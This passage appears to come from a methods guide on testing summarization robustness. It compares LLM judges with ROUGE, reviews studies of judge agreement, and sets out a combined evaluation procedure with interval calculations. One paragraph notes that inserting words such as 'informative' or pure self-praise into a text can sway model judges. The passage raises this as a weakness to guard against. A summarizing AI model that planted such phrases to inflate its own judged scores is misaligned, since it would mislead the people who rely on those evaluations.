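Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, collected more than 94,000 judgments on 6,744 machine-written summaries. The nine judges, mostly small open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, each saw an article, a human summary and a machine summary, and chose the better summary. Fang and colleagues kept the summaries to about 100 words to limit the effect of length. They also showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice changed.

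The model judges rarely chose the human summary. They chose the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one, as measured by the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. Only the smallest judge, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, didn't follow this pattern. When the two summaries were similar, the judges' choices depended more on which came first.

Part of this pattern is expected. Fang and colleagues produced the summaries with the highest overlap by having models rephrase the human summary, and a judge has little reason to prefer either of two near-copies. Nobody rated the pairs independently, so some machine summaries may have been better than the human ones. That is plausible for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose human-written highlights are often poor summaries.

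The result still matters for robustness tests that measure how often a judge prefers the model's output to the reference. If an edit makes the model use fewer of the reference's words, ROUGE falls, and the lower overlap could also make the judge prefer the output more often. The edit would then appear to have improved the summaries. Asking the judge to compare the clean output directly with the edited one avoids this problem because a machine wrote both.

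#### Agreement depends on the people and the task

Narayanan used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated on the same scale. The scores from the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, but with the crowd workers' ratings at only 0.03 to 0.07. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd workers stayed close to zero.

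The crowd workers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the others. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarized it. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did. The two groups' ratings may differ partly because the experts saw each other's scores before their second round and the crowd workers didn't. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless it specifies which humans and how they rated.

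How well a model judge works also depends on the task. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker in an interview meant. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the broad trends in human ratings of the models, but its scores differed substantially in size from the human scores and often diverged from them when the meaning wasn't literal. The researchers recommend using judges to rule out weak models but not to replace human raters. However, they had people rate only 60 responses, using different criteria from the judge's.

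#### A high score for code that can't run

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, describes an extreme failure, though with computer code rather than summaries. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of a model trained to write Python. The share of answers that were invalid Python rose from 0.42% in the first run to 66.90% in the second, but the judge's score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The cause of the increase in invalid answers is unknown.

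That score counts a problem as solved if the judge approves at least one of 32 answers, which hides most of the bad answers. With a single attempt per problem, the judge did score the damaged model 16 points below the original. But it approved 61% of the answers that couldn't run, compared with 83% of those with valid syntax.

Nearly all the invalid answers had a mismatched closing bracket. That stops a program from running but would barely affect a reader of a summary, so the study doesn't show that judges overlook equally bad summaries. Fetanat's recommendation to report the judge's score alongside a quick check that uses no model does apply to summaries. For code the check is a syntax check, while for summaries it can be ROUGE, the length of the output and the number of foreign letters.

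#### Why ROUGE is still worth reporting

ROUGE is fast enough to run on every output, including summaries of all 11,490 CNN and Daily Mail test articles after every kind of edit. BERTScore is not much slower. Zhang and colleagues used it to score 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 5.4 seconds for a BLEU program. Large model judges are far more expensive, which led Dev and colleagues to cut most of their tests to ten items.

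ROUGE is also repeatable. The same texts, program and settings give the same scores years later, as long as the program doesn't use random sampling to average them. Scores from a model judge can be harder to reproduce because a company can change or withdraw the model at any time.

Finally, ROUGE contains no model that a text can mislead. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which inserting a word such as "informative" into a text swayed the model judge, and UniEval gave a high score to a text that consisted only of self-praise. Such phrases don't raise a ROUGE score unless the reference contains them. ROUGE also has serious weaknesses, but a researcher can work them out by hand from the formula, which nobody can do for a neural network.

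### A combined procedure

The following steps use ROUGE for the whole test set and more expensive methods where ROUGE is weakest.

1. Check that the edit kept the meaning of the source, since otherwise the output ought to change too. For paraphrases, an entailment model can test whether the original sentence follows from the edited one and vice versa. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* used an entailment check on its own edits. For typos, a program can confirm that names and numbers are unchanged. A person should also read a sample, because entailment models make mistakes.

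2. Fix the scorer and report its settings. Otherwise a change in the scorer can look like a change in the model. For ROUGE this means the package, version, tokenizer and stemming. For BERTScore it means the language model, the layer, any rescaling, and whether the score is precision, recall or F1. The last choice can be decisive: on image captions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation with human ratings of 0.89 for recall but 0.32 for F1. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that removing common words or punctuation can also affect such metrics, although averaging over many texts cancels some of the variation. For a judge, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, recommend reporting the model's version, the date of use, the prompt and how the final score is calculated.

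3. Score the raw outputs, then normalize them by converting look-alike letters and undoing copied typos and synonyms, and score them again. This separates copying from other changes. BERTScore, the entailment model and the judge should get the normalized text, in the same layout for both outputs, so that odd characters and spacing don't disturb them.

4. Run the model on the clean input a second time. The two clean outputs show how much the score varies when nobody edits anything. If ROUGE-1 for one article often differs by 0.05 between clean runs, a difference of 0.05 after an edit means little for that article. The averages of the two clean runs should be almost the same. If they aren't, something else has changed, such as the version of the model. Alternating clean and edited runs over the same few days reduces this risk.

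5. Report paired differences with intervals. For each article, subtract the clean score from the edited score, then average the differences. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard articles, which affects both scores.

6. Add a semantic metric, since ROUGE alone can't distinguish a synonym from an error. An entailment check against the clean article is the best choice if the main worry is false statements, and BERTScore's recall or an entailment check against the reference suits omissions. Combining metrics can help too. When Chen and Eger gave an entailment metric 20% of the weight and BERTScore 80%, accuracy on their difficult test rose by about 24% of BERTScore's original value, and the correlation with human ratings of translations rose by about 4%. Neural metrics have quirks that make one of them insufficient on its own. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation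 Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that small changes disturbed BLEURT and a similar metric, COMET, more when the original translation was good, and current models usually write good text.

7. Have people compare a random sample of clean and edited outputs without knowing which is which. They should see the clean article and the two summaries in random order, and choose the better one or call it a tie. This is the only step that measures directly what readers think of the change.

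#### Calculating the intervals

Suppose that 200 articles have an average drop of 0.02 in ROUGE-1, and that the differences for single articles have a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% interval is roughly:

average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of articles)

The 95% confidence interval for the average drop is 0.02 ± 0.011, so the true average drop is probably between 0.009 and 0.031. If the researcher ignored the pairing, and the scores within each set had a standard deviation of 0.12, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.12²/200 + 0.12²/200), or 0.024. The interval would then include zero, and the same data would seem to show no reliable drop.

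Another method is to draw many random samples of articles, keeping each article's two scores together, and see how much the average difference varies from sample to sample. Fetanat drew 5,000 such samples from the coding problems.

For the human comparison, the margin depends on the share of pairs, p, in which people prefer the clean output, and on the number of pairs, n:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

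With p near 0.5 and 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 0.10. If people prefer the clean output in 60 of 100 pairs, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, which barely suggests harm. Halving the margin to 5 percentage points takes about 400 pairs. Ties reduce the number of useful pairs, so if 40 of the 100 are ties, the margin for the other 60 is about 13 points.

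The summaries shown to human readers have to be a random sample, because people who see only those with the largest ROUGE drops can't discover errors that left ROUGE unchanged. It also helps to include some pairs where one summary contains a planted error, because agreement between raters doesn't prove that they are looking for the right thing. The crowd workers in SummEval agreed with each other but barely distinguished good systems from bad ones.

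After people have rated the sample, the researcher can have a model judge rate the same pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. If its choices largely match the human ratings, the researcher can use it on the remaining outputs. Otherwise, its scores for those outputs are weak evidence of what readers would prefer.

### What the combinations of results suggest

Comparing the change in ROUGE with the change in quality, as judged by people or by a judge that agrees with them, gives four possible patterns:

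| ROUGE | Judged quality | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model lost or distorted content |
| Falls | Holds | The model used other words, chose other valid facts, changed the length or copied altered letters |
| Holds | Falls | The error affects few words, or words that don't match the reference |
| Holds | Holds | The model withstood the edit, or the test was too weak |

When ROUGE and a model judge's score both fall, the summaries have most likely gotten worse, but the two drops can have separate causes. A homoglyph (a look-alike character) copied from the edited input into the summary lowers ROUGE and may also confuse the judge. If both scores recover once the researcher replaces the homoglyphs with the original characters, the summaries had lost nothing that a reader would miss.

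When ROUGE falls but quality does not, the other scores help identify the cause. If ROUGE recovers after normalization, the model probably copied altered letters from the source. If precision falls while recall stays the same, the output has probably become longer. If neither explains the drop and the article still supports every statement, the model has probably reworded the content or selected different facts. This often happens when the source has been paraphrased.

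The opposite case, where ROUGE stays steady but quality falls, is the most dangerous for a study that reports only ROUGE. An added "not", a wrong date or a changed name removes very few matches. In the study of hospital notes, a false diagnosis appeared in a quarter of the summaries while ROUGE-L hardly moved. An entailment check against the article may catch such errors, and a program can list names and numbers in the output that the article doesn't contain. A high average score can also hide a few badly damaged summaries among many unchanged ones, so the researcher should read the lowest-scoring summaries too.

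When scores and ratings both hold steady, the model may be robust, the edit may have missed every important word, or the tokenizer may have deleted most of the text before scoring. A sample of 100 pairs also can't rule out a modest loss, since an even split is compatible with readers preferring the clean output in almost 60% of cases. To check whether the test could have detected harm, the researcher can deliberately damage some of the clean outputs and have the same scorers and raters evaluate them. If those results don't fall, an unchanged result for the edited inputs is no evidence of robustness.
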